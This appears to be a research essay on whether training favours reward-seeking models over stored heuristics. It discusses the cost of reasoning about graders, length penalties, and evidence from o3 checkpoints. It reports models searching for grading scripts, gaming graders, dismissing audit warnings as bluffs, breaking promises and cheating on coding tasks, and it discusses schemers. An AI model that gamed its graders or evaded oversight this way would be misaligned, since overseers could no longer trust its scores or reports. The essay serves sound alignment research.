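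The June card does test whether awareness affects behavior. In a sample of the high-risk coding environments, Anthropic suppressed the directions for grader awareness at every layer, weakly enough that output quality barely fell. The model then did less of three things that the researchers believe graders had encouraged: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its own good conduct, and announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, most of all when Anthropic suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. The content of its solutions stayed much the same.

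In these environments, awareness of the grader seems to have raised the score. If the computation it takes matters only through its effect on reward, training put no pressure on the model to lose it. But the gain came from presentation, where one would expect the judging model's preferences to matter most and where a few stored habits could raise the score nearly as much. A further experiment points toward such habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same three behaviors became less common and the reward fell, but awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts was triggering part of the behavior. Awareness was also low in transcripts of real use inside the company, so the model doesn't appear to make the same inference everywhere it is used.

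The suppression experiment measures the benefit of awareness, but not how much capacity awareness takes from the task. Blocking a direction in a trained network doesn't make the freed capacity available to the task, because the other weights developed with that direction in place. Measuring the lost capacity would require training similar models with and without a reason to track the grader, giving them tasks that strain their depth or width, and comparing their performance where the grader's preferences make no difference. No such experiment appears in the cards.

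## The price of reasoning about the grader in writing

A policy can get past the depth limit on its inference about the grader by writing before it answers. With GPT-3's 96 layers, 300 written tokens allow a chain of computation up to 300 × 96 = 28,800 layers long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits from the top of the network back to the bottom. That is still enough for the policy to write that the `nthroot_mod` report covers only one case, that the project's older tests used composite numbers, and that the broad fix is therefore safer.

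Developers can count the resources that written inference uses. Writing 300 tokens takes 300 more forward passes and uses up 300 tokens of the context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists context lengths for reinforcement learning of 64,000 tokens for reasoning tasks and 96,000 or 128,000 for other kinds. One 300-token passage fills less than half a percent of the shortest context, but an agent that wrote such a passage before each of 100 actions would fill almost a quarter of the longest.

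Like other extra computation, tokens about the grader don't lower the reward in training as long as the answer still fits and scores the same, so developers who want shorter answers have to build length into the reward. Developers still pay for the computing time, which matters over a whole training run.

### How developers charge for tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in each prompt and reward the model for hitting it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives their formula as:

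reward = correct − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short loses 0.3 points. So if a task needs 1,200 tokens and the target is 2,000, writing 300 extra tokens about the grader raises the reward by 0.09, whether or not they are useful.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger training recipe that uses this penalty. The prompt tells the model to think for at most N tokens, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. Training applies the penalty for about 300 steps, followed by about 100 steps with a variant that encourages the model to use fewer tokens when it can.

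Other recipes multiply instead of subtracting. In *HMPO* (2026), the formula is:

final reward = accuracy reward × token reward

The token reward falls smoothly as a correct answer gets longer, and it is zero once the answer exceeds a budget that adapts during training. Because the token reward is multiplied by the accuracy reward, a correct answer over the budget earns nothing, whereas adding the two would still give it a point for accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) also multiplies, but its length term starts to fall only when the answer approaches the budget, so a policy well under the budget can write about the grader without losing reward.

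*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives the model a fixed number of tokens for several problems, for example 5,120 tokens for three, and applies no penalty. Reasoning about the grader doesn't reduce the reward if all three solutions still fit. If they don't, the model loses the reward for whatever it had no room to solve.

The penalty for writing out reasoning about the grader can also vary within one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty and context window. A policy trained this way could learn to reason about the grader in the mode with the loosest limits and skip it in the mode with the tightest. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a method called the Adaptive Length Penalty, in which the model makes several attempts at each prompt and the penalty per token is higher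 when most attempts succeed.

### The break-even point

The simplest penalty takes off λ points for every token. Suppose the task itself needs L tokens, and that writing n more tokens about the grader changes the expected score from S₀ to S₁. The expected reward then goes from S₀ − λL to S₁ − λ(L + n), which is an improvement only if

S₁ − S₀ > λn

At λ = 0.0001, a 300-token passage has to raise the expected score by more than 0.03 to outweigh its length penalty. If passing is worth 1 point, the passage must turn failure into success in more than 3 of every 100 episodes. At Aggarwal and Welleck's rate of 0.0003, 300 tokens beyond the target length would have to do so in more than 9 of every 100.

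The two fixes for `nthroot_mod` show when reasoning can meet this condition. With the invented scores used earlier, the narrow fix earns 1.2 if the hidden tests cover only the reported case and 0.2 if they go further, while the broad fix always earns 1.1. Let s be the share of similar tasks whose hidden tests go further. As before, a policy that never thinks about the grader should always write the narrow fix when s is below 10% and the broad fix otherwise. A policy that reasons perfectly picks the better fix every time. Before paying for tokens, it gains:

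- 0.9 × s when s is below 10%
- 0.1 × (1 − s) when s is above 10%

The gain is largest at s = 10%, where it is 0.09. At λ = 0.0001, a 300-token passage raises net reward when s is between about 3% and 70%. At λ = 0.0003, the gain only equals the penalty at s = 10% and is smaller than the penalty at every other share. OpenAI's audit implies a minimum share of roughly 5% for SWE-bench Verified. At 5%, the gain would be 0.045, which exceeds the penalty at the lower rate. But a policy that recognized only half of the affected tasks would gain about half as much and lose reward overall.

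A policy can improve these odds by choosing when to reason. If it writes the passage only when something in the prompt suggests unusual tests, and this happens in one episode in five, the average penalty falls from 0.03 to 0.006. The policy would need a quick way to recognize such prompts, which could itself be a stored heuristic.

When accuracy is multiplied by a length term, a failed attempt loses nothing for being long. Suppose 300 extra tokens lower the length term from 0.80 to 0.75. A policy that solves half of its tasks must then raise its success rate by about 3.3 percentage points to make up the loss, while one that solves a tenth needs only about 0.7 points. The Adaptive Length Penalty also penalizes tokens less on hard prompts. Under either scheme, the penalty for reasoning about the grader is smallest on tasks the policy usually fails, which are also the tasks where it has the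 most room to raise the score.

### How strongly training responds

*The Policy Cliff* describes the penalty in *L1* as a tie-breaker, because a small penalty is enough to make one of several equally accurate policies the best. If a kludge and a reward-seeker pass the same tests, any per-token penalty favors the kludge, since it doesn't write out reasoning about the grader.

The training algorithm can amplify a small difference in reward. *DeepSeek-V4* uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares attempts at the same prompt and, in its original form, divides the differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 16 attempts all pass, half of them use an extra 300 tokens, and the length penalty is λ = 0.0001 per token. The rewards then differ by 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the longer attempts score two standard deviations below the shorter ones. If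 half the attempts had failed, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and the same difference would be only 0.06 standard deviations. A length penalty therefore has its greatest effect on prompts the policy already solves reliably, where thinking about the grader is least useful.

In experiments, models quickly shorten their answers when training penalizes tokens. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the penalty λ during training, raising it when the average answer exceeds a budget and lowering it when answers are short enough. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 300 steps with budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The average length soon fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. Training may leave other small inefficiencies in place, but it seems to remove wasted tokens when the penalty is large enough.

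However, such a penalty does not specifically target reasoning about the grader. Training removes the tokens that contribute least to the score, and these could just as well be repeated checks of the arithmetic. A model can also avoid the penalty without reasoning less. In early versions of the recipe in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, the penalty counted only tokens in the block set aside for reasoning, and the model learned to close the block early. The researchers fixed this by counting the whole response, but even that penalty does not cover inference the model makes without writing it down.

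An agent may also learn about the grader by looking for it instead of reasoning about it. Højmark and colleagues report that both early and late checkpoints from the o3 run opened a grading script or searched for the grader, in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. One such action can reveal what would take many tokens to guess. But some training recipes penalize tool calls. *K2-Horizon* lists penalties of between 0.05 and 0.3 points for tool calls on three of its five kinds of task, and lists no length penalty among its reward settings. On two of those three, the tool-call penalty applies only to correct attempts.

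### Reasoning about grading in an o3 training run

These calculations measure the burden of written reasoning but not how much of it training produces. The most detailed public evidence on that comes from a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026). They studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. They ran checkpoints from this period on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. An automated monitor then searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. This includes inferring what the grader rewards, but also wondering whether a monitor will notice a broken rule.

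Metagaming became more common on both kinds of task as training went on. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment environments. On the engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero, so the increase came from other thoughts about grading and oversight. The model also wrote about reward and searched its environment for a grader more often. In one coding task with no valid solution, it considered whether hidden tests would run after submission and catch its workaround. More recent OpenAI training runs show a similar increase.

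Not every reasoning model has developed this habit. The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* says that DeepSeek R1 cheated in training by giving a final answer even when it couldn't work one out. According to the post, the way this behavior emerged never looked like R1 guessing what would be rewarded. R1 got reward from lucky guesses without using tokens to reason about the grader, as a kludge would.

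### Whether it displaced other reasoning

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested whether metagaming increased in o3 because the model wrote more about everything. They used an environment called Log Falsification, where an agent at a treatment plant records values above a required limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the total number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant.

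The new reasoning may have replaced other reasoning, in which case the model lost whatever that reasoning had contributed, or it may have been too short to affect the total. The monitor records whether a sample contains any metagaming, not how much, and by the end of this stretch it flagged 54.9% of samples. Suppose a typical sample has 2,000 tokens of reasoning. If each flagged sample contained one 20-token remark about the grader, the average length would rise by 11 tokens, or about half a percent, too little to notice on a graph. If each contained 600 such tokens, the average would rise by about 330 unless the model cut something else.

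The published examples suggest that passages about the grader can be long, so they seem more likely to displace other reasoning in at least some samples. But the reasoning they displace may not have been useful. Reasoning models often repeat themselves, and a model that becomes more efficient during training has tokens left over. Log Falsification also tests whether the agent will lie, and its task needs little problem-solving. A better test would use hard coding tasks with a fixed number of tokens and measure whether attempts with more reasoning about the grader contain less debugging and fail more often.

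In another environment, the extra reasoning seems to have changed little. The model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had earlier submitted in private, and it could falsify the copy. As training went on, the model considered a wider range of hypotheses about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Reasoning that doesn't change what a policy does can't raise its score, and any length penalty would lower it. But the model wasn't trained in this environment, so training couldn't remove the wasted reasoning there.

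### When models write about the grader

Metagaming depends on the incentives described in the prompt. In a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In a second version, a score below the same threshold would block deployment, so the model had a reason to answer well. Several measures of the model's awareness of being evaluated rose significantly during training in the first version but not in the second. The model seems to have metagamed mainly when the apparent incentive conflicted with doing the task well.

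In online discussion of the study, one of the researchers reported almost no reasoning about oversight or feedback on very simple coding tasks, but a lot on tasks like fixing bugs in a codebase. This selectivity keeps the average amount of such reasoning low. Højmark and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may rely on heuristics about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that look like its training environments.

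Schoen and Nitishinskaya report very little metagaming in deployment. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable. At 300 tokens each, passages this rare would add less than a tenth of a token to the average turn. But these figures include only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, and real users rarely give a model much reason to think about graders, so they are weak evidence of how many tokens such reasoning takes up during training.

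Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in Log Falsification, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible coding task. In the question-answering test it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that in Log Falsification the model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

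Written reasoning is an incomplete measure of how often a model aims at the grader. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a checkpoint acted this way without spending any tokens on working out what the grader rewards.

### A toy environment with very long reasoning

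*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* studies this behavior in a simpler setting, using a prompt whose instruction conflicts with a hint that an odd number earns reward. The late checkpoint from the o3 run followed the hint consistently more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, across different wordings of the instruction. It also followed the hint when the label was "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". This suggests that it was responding to the meaning of the label and not just to an odd number in a conspicuous place.

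The checkpoint did a lot of work to find the hint. In one version, the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language with only eight commands. This turned the hint into several hundred symbols, mostly plus and minus signs. The late checkpoint decoded it entirely through written reasoning and then followed it. By the break-even formula, if the hint decides a whole point of reward, decoding it increases net reward as long as it takes fewer than 1/λ tokens, which is 10,000 at λ = 0.0001 and about 3,300 at λ = 0.0003.

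When the hint was in plain text, reading it took almost no work, but the model still went through nearly every plausible interpretation of the prompt repeatedly. Warnings gave it more to reason about. The researchers told it that following the hint would be misaligned, that a given percentage of responses would be audited, or that a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. None of these warnings completely stopped the behavior. In some samples, the late checkpoint reasoned that nobody could review such a large dataset, so the threat must be a bluff. One of the researchers describes several levels of speculation about what "they would want me to think", and says the model's reasoning in ordinary chat was often similar in style and length.

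If reasoning of this kind ran to 3,000 tokens, with a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, it would have to raise the expected score by 0.3 to make up for its length, although a few words would have been enough to note what the hint rewards. The running-cost objection is therefore right that a reward-seeker can use far more tokens on the grader than an efficient one would need. But capabilities training either produced this habit or failed to remove it, so the pressure against long reasoning can't have been very strong. Both points are uncertain because the toy prompt is unusual, and the model may have reasoned more briefly about graders it met often in training.

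### What the transcripts show about motives

People who have read these transcripts disagree about what kind of policy produced them. A commenter on the toy environment argued that one would expect a model close to a pure reward-seeker to take the hint this openly. A schemer, or a model that wants to be deployed, would have a reason not to take the hint, because doing so reveals misalignment. The researcher replied that nobody can tell which kind of policy this is. The model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers secretly wanted it to take the hint. It also hadn't had any safety training yet, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned could have bad consequences.

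The researcher added that a policy with a goal beyond the episode could come to rely on a reward-seeking heuristic, since it wouldn't need to think about the distant goal in most contexts. If so, a schemer could save most of the tokens it would otherwise use for strategic reasoning, and the length of its written reasoning would no longer distinguish it from a reward-seeker. The commenter still thought that following the hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer.

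Another critic questioned whether metagaming is a meaningful category. In one transcript from the study, the late checkpoint answers a question from a dataset that tests what models know about their own situation. The question asks whether some displayed text is part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behavior. The model speculates at length about who wrote the question and which dataset it came from. The critic found the question ambiguous and had to look up the dataset's paper to work out the intended answer, which is roughly what the model was trying to do from memory. On this view, a reader can't decide what lies outside a scenario without asking what its author meant.

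The researcher answered that the study included this transcript because it is hard to interpret, and that the study described metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that is harmless in itself. In clearer cases, the model reasons about monitors and rewards that appear nowhere in its task. The researcher also cited experiments by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and the critic accepted this.

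The critic's point affects how much of this text to attribute to reward-seeking. An instruction-follower faced with the same ambiguous question might write much of the same reasoning, so the monitor's figures probably overstate how often reward-seeking adds tokens. This explanation works less well for the toy environment, where the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after increasingly emphatic instructions not to.

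## Storing conclusions about the grader instead of deriving them each time

If the length penalty is 0.0001 per token, a policy that writes 300 tokens about the grader in every episode loses 0.03 points of reward per episode. It could avoid most of that loss by storing its conclusions. Someone in a new job may spend weeks finding out what the manager looks for, then mostly stop thinking about it. If a reward-seeker can do the same, the objection that this reasoning loses reward applies only to episodes in which it meets something new.

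Redwood Research makes this reply for a policy that cares about the return on each single action. Return is the reward from that point on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return at step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at a step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. According to Redwood Research, such a policy can cache most of its reasoning instead of doing a separate calculation for every action, and only has to generalize as though it wanted return. Limits on computation make it somewhat less plausible if an action is a single token, because an episode of 10,000 tokens would then have 10,000 separate targets, with one forward pass to deal with each. An ordinary reward-seeker mostly avoids this problem because the tokens in an episode usually share one reward, so one conclusion about the grader applies to all of them.

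Mallen and Shlegeris say the reply also applies to reward-seekers and schemers, which could use fast heuristics on familiar tasks and still pursue their own goals in new situations.

### What stored answers save

Suppose the policy starts each episode with a quick check for a stored answer that fits. Let k be the cost of the check, C the cost of full inference about the grader, and q the share of episodes that no stored answer fits. Then:

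expected cost per episode = k + q × C

With q = 0.05 and C = 0.03, the second term is 0.0015. The check may add nothing to this, because a policy can recognize a familiar kind of task within a forward pass it runs anyway. If it writes five tokens to make the check, k is 0.0005 and the total is 0.002, a fifteenth of the 0.03 for inferring everything every time. If passing is worth 1 point, thinking about the grader then has to turn failure into success in only 2 of 1,000 episodes, instead of 30.

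A real check would make mistakes, either missing an unfamiliar grader or setting off a long, useless inference about a familiar one. The table compares four policies using invented numbers. It assumes that full inference always finds the right answer and that the habitual response loses 0.9 points in every unfamiliar episode, as the narrow fix to `nthroot_mod` does when the hidden tests go beyond the report. The imperfect check misses a fifth of the unfamiliar episodes and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the familiar ones.

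| Policy | Calculation | Reward lost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge that always uses its stored response | 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Reward-seeker that infers every time | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Reward-seeker with stored answers and a perfect check | 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Reward-seeker with stored answers and an imperfect check | 0.0005 + 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.095 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.014 |

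About two-thirds of the loss in the last row comes from unfamiliar episodes that the check misses. Once a policy has stored most of its answers, it loses more from treating a new grader as an old one than from long reasoning.

The table is generous to reward-seekers because inference is decisive in every unfamiliar episode. Storage also reduces the benefit of thinking about the grader along with the cost, since the kludge has a good answer in the other 95% of episodes too. If L is what the habitual response loses in an unfamiliar episode, a reward-seeker with a perfect check beats the kludge when:

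q × (L − C) > k

At L = 0.9, this holds when q is above about 0.06%. At L = 0.02 it never holds, because the inference uses more than it recovers. So even when storing answers makes the running cost very small, the kludge can still be slightly ahead. The result depends on how badly habits do when the grader is new, which doesn't seem to have been measured in real training runs.

### What stored answers take up

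Carlsmith raises the main difficulty with this reply in a footnote about schemers. A schemer could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time, but the stored conclusion might then take up the same sort of space in the parameters as a goal does.

Storing conclusions about the grader saves a reward-seeker computation on each task but makes its description longer. In the earlier example, the reward-seeker's description was 1,000 bits shorter than the kludge's. If each stored conclusion takes 50 bits, twenty of them use up that advantage. A reward-seeker that stored a response for every task would have a longer description than the kludge, because it would hold the kludge's list as well as a pointer to reward, the check and the inference procedure.

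How fast the advantage disappears depends on what the policy stores. A finished response, such as "when a special case is missing, add a line for it", is as quick to use as a kludge's and takes up as much room. A belief about graders can take up much less room because it covers many cases. "Hidden tests for bug reports often cover neighboring cases" applies to `nthroot_mod` and to thousands of other repairs, though the policy still has to work out what follows for each function. Beliefs like this probably come from pretraining and add nothing to the reward-seeker's length, but the quirks of one company's reward model probably take up about as much space in a reward-seeker as in a kludge.

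A policy could also store its conclusions outside the weights. Carlsmith suspects that a conclusion in memory starts to look like one in the parameters, but says an external memory bank may differ in important ways. One difference is that a note like "the style reviewer likes docstrings" takes up no parameters, and reading it incurs no length penalty if the penalty counts only what the policy writes. But the policy can reuse its notes only if developers let them carry over from one training episode to the next. A kludge could also read the note and follow it like any other instruction.

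The same footnote raises a more serious problem for the reply. Carlsmith suggests that once a stored conclusion drives good behavior, gradient descent might fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. Suppose a reward-seeker has concluded that it should always cover neighboring cases, and this always scores well in training. Its scores then don't depend on whether it still connects that habit to reward, so training doesn't reinforce the connection. A reward-seeker that never has to think about the grader uses the least computation, but it is also the most likely to stop having reward as a goal.

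### What still separates a reward-seeker from a kludge

On familiar tasks, a reward-seeker with stored answers behaves like a kludge, a collection of heuristics. Mallen and Shlegeris, drawing on Vivek Hebbar's work, note that a policy with a more general goal has to know when to override its heuristics in order to act differently from a kludge. Suppose the coding agent finds a log file showing that the style model is broken and gives every submission the same score. A reward-seeker stops polishing its comments, while a kludge writes its usual tidy ones. An instruction-follower also writes tidy comments, because the user still wants readable code.

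Definitions of reward-seeking differ on how much reasoning a policy can replace with stored answers and still qualify. *Physics of RL* loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, across a set of environments, and acts on that reasoning. At the other extreme is a policy that has memorized a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. A policy that looks up its answer in 95% of episodes is a marginal case under this definition, and each new stored answer makes it more marginal. Redwood Research defines reward-seeking by how the policy generalizes, so a policy could store nearly everything and still count. Generalization is the better guide to what a policy will do after training. If a policy runs mostly on stored answers, how it generalizes depends on when it overrides them.

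Stored heuristics can also help reward-seeking develop. *Physics of RL* sketches a variant of its model in which learning local heuristics increases the reward from reward-seeking reasoning, but not the other way around. For example, a policy that has learned to write good tests can use that skill when it reasons about what a grader will check. Reward-seeking emerges more easily in this variant than in the version the post analyzes, which keeps the two kinds of skill separate.

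### Whether unused overrides decay

If overrides separate the two policies, it matters whether training preserves them. A schemer's unused propensities might atrophy, and so could a reward-seeker's unused overrides. Mallen and Shlegeris connect atrophy in schemers with simplicity, because a network is simpler without the part that determines when not to pursue reward, and it doesn't need that part if those circumstances never come up.

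An unused override may decay slowly. A circuit that has no effect on the output gets no gradient, so the reward signal doesn't change it. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that gets no other updates loses a millionth of its size per step, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. That would leave the override almost intact. Interference could do more damage, because updates for other tasks change weights that the override shares with them, and training won't repair the override if it never runs. How quickly this happens in large models is hard to predict from theory.

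A reward-seeker's overrides should last longer than a schemer's, because training uses them. At q = 0.05, a million episodes contain 50,000 that no stored answer fits. Mallen and Shlegeris expect such episodes to strengthen general motives. When the policy lacks a suitable heuristic but knows which actions would score well, reinforcement learning makes it rely more on whatever led it to those actions. But each of these episodes can also add a new stored answer, so q falls as training continues on the same tasks, and the overrides get less use.

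If q falls far enough, reward itself starts to work against the overrides. The check runs in every episode, so its false alarms cost reward whether or not an override is ever needed. With the imperfect check from the table, the reward-seeker's losses exceed the kludge's when q is below about 0.5%. Training would then favor a policy that checks less often, even if unused circuits never decayed. (How many stored answers a given variety of training tasks requires is the subject of the next section.)

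### Habits and plans in animals

Neuroscientists have studied a similar trade-off in animals, and some of them also use the word "cached". *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes two ways a brain can choose an action: looking up a stored value for each action, or searching through the likely consequences. Looking up a value is quick, but stored values adjust slowly when circumstances change. Searching makes better use of limited experience, but it becomes less accurate as the chain of consequences grows. The paper proposes that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain.

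The evidence comes largely from devaluation experiments. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. A lightly trained rat presses less when it returns to the lever, but in many of these experiments, rats with much longer training keep pressing even though they no longer want the food. According to the theory, this is because long experience makes the stored value reliable enough to use instead of the search.

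Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, weigh accuracy against time. In their model, an animal deliberates when:

value of better information > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

The right-hand side is the reward the animal could have earned in the time it spends thinking. For a language model, the equivalent is the length penalty times the number of tokens, which turns the condition into the break-even rule for written reasoning. The model of Keramati and colleagues also predicts that an animal with two almost equally good options keeps deliberating even after long training, because a small error in a stored value could change its choice. If policies behave similarly, a reward-seeker would keep reasoning longest about close calls, like the choice between the narrow and broad fixes.

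The comparison with animals is limited because these theories include a separate mechanism that determines when the animal relies on a stored value, and a language model has no such mechanism built in. It would have to learn one, and training would shape that mechanism only through its effect on the score. The devaluation experiment still carries over well. An experimenter could change what the grader rewards, outside the task, and then test whether the habit persists.

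### Changing a belief about the grader

Højmark and colleagues came close to such a test when they taught copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. The beliefs concerned coding style as well as honesty. In one copy's training documents, for example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Each copy trains on about 4,600 documents per party, or about 20 million tokens in all. The coding tasks that follow mention neither preference, so a copy can act on one only by using what is in its weights.

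Putting the preference in the prompt would have been simpler but less reliable. A model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or treat it as a test. When GPT-5.5 read a prompt in which the grader and the user wanted different styles, it took the conflict for a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

The measure, as Højmark and colleagues define it in their summary of the work, is the difference between the two copies:

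grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the opposite − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The experiment sets two parties against each other because this prevents the model from inferring that one shares the other's preference. In preliminary experiments with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started to write comprehensions.

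Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), when averaging over many tasks, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. In the experiment on broken promises, the gap is 78 percentage points (4.2 in log-odds) for the late o3 checkpoint and 16 points (about 0.75) for the early one.

They also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the correct answer for each. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the measure slightly favored the grader over the user even for the model trained to please users. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model, which had learned its role least well and came from a base model that already leaned toward the grader.

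### What happened over the o3 run

For each of four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to favor the grader's preferences over those of each other party grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model didn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the fine-tuning documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them, but the researchers found that neither explanation could adequately account for the trend.

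The promise experiment shows an override most clearly. Before the extra fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise in most samples, and documents saying that the grader rewards task completion barely changed that rate. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty cut it to 9%. The model had a strong tendency to finish the task even if that meant breaking its promise, but it mostly stopped doing so when its belief about the grader changed. A fixed habit would have persisted, as lever-pressing does in heavily trained rats.

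More training also made o3 more sensitive to what the grader rewards, which is the reverse of the trend in rats and of what the theory of habit predicts. The tasks in o3's training may have been too varied for habits to take over, or the run may have ended before they did. Using a belief about the grader may also take so little computation that training doesn't favor replacing it with a habit. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but none of them suggests that the computation needed to work out what the grader rewards was pushing the model away from reward-seeking during this run.

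### Reward hackers and narrow tricks

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models trained to cheat had learned only a few tricks, in which case new information about whether the grader prefers loops or comprehensions should hardly affect them. They used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues report that this smaller rise matches Redwood Research's own judgment that the Kimi model had internalized cheating less strongly.

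Loops and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating, so learning more ways to cheat can't easily explain the jump to 86 points. The training seems to have strengthened a general connection between what the model believes about the grader and what it does. We would expect this from a reward-seeker that stores beliefs about graders and works out the action when it needs one. The evidence comes from only two models, and the effect was modest in one of them, so cheating may not always generalize this way.

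### What the experiments imply about cost

In these experiments, the model had to recall the grader's preference and apply it, not infer it from clues in the task. For a choice between loops and comprehensions, that takes very little work. Recall can still use tokens. In one example transcript selected by Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 checkpoint writes several sentences about what code graders reward before it puts single quotes around every string. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 30-token reminder lowers the reward by 0.003, a tenth of the penalty for the 300-token passage. The experiments don't show how much space the belief takes up. The researchers adjusted all of o3's weights, and reinforcement learning might use more space or less to store the same fact.

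The model also has to recall a stored belief at the right moment. The trend over the o3 run was strong on short Python tasks and on the promise task, but mixed on longer agentic coding tasks and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma. Højmark and colleagues noticed weak recall, which they associate with harder tasks, and it persisted in some environments even after they changed the usual fine-tuning recipe to make the facts more prominent.

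In terms of the cost formula, such a model misses most of the episodes in which it should override its habits. It does almost no thinking about the grader and, on those tasks, behaves like a kludge. A belief acquired from graded coding episodes, instead of from synthetic documents, might come up more readily during coding. Testing that would require changing what a real grader rewards partway through training.

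## How varied training must be before one general goal beats many stored heuristics

The variety of training affects how often a reward-seeker meets a grader that none of its stored answers fits, and how much a kludge has to store. If each type of task needs its own heuristic, a kludge's description grows with the number of task types, while "get reward" stays the same length. The reward-seeker uses extra computation instead, but the amount per episode doesn't have to grow with the number of task types. So above some level of variety the general goal should have the advantage, but that level could be anywhere from two task types to more than any developer will ever use.

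### Storage against computation

Suppose there are N task types, each heuristic takes h bits, and the general goal adds a fixed F bits to the network, including any new circuitry for working out what graders reward. Then:

kludge's extra length = N × h

reward-seeker's extra length = F

A reward-seeker and a set of stored heuristics take the same number of bits to describe when N = F / h, where N is the number of task types, F is the number of bits for the reward-seeker, and h is the number of bits for each heuristic. Suppose each heuristic takes 50 bits. If pretraining has already supplied the circuitry for reward-seeking, F is just a 50-bit pointer to it, and the reward-seeker is shorter as soon as there are two task types. If reinforcement learning has to build a million bits of new circuitry, the reward-seeker is shorter only above 20,000 task types. The o3 experiments couldn't measure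 how much of the circuitry was new, so they don't narrow this range.

A goal's shorter description helps only if training favors short descriptions, which it would have to do if the heuristics no longer fit in the network. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay arguing that training pushes agents toward a single explicit goal, concedes that pursuing such a goal is slow and that heuristics often do just as well much faster. But its author argues in the comments that in a varied enough environment, the necessary heuristics would exceed the agent's memory. Training would then have to build something that generates new heuristics while the agent runs, and would aim it at whatever training rewards.

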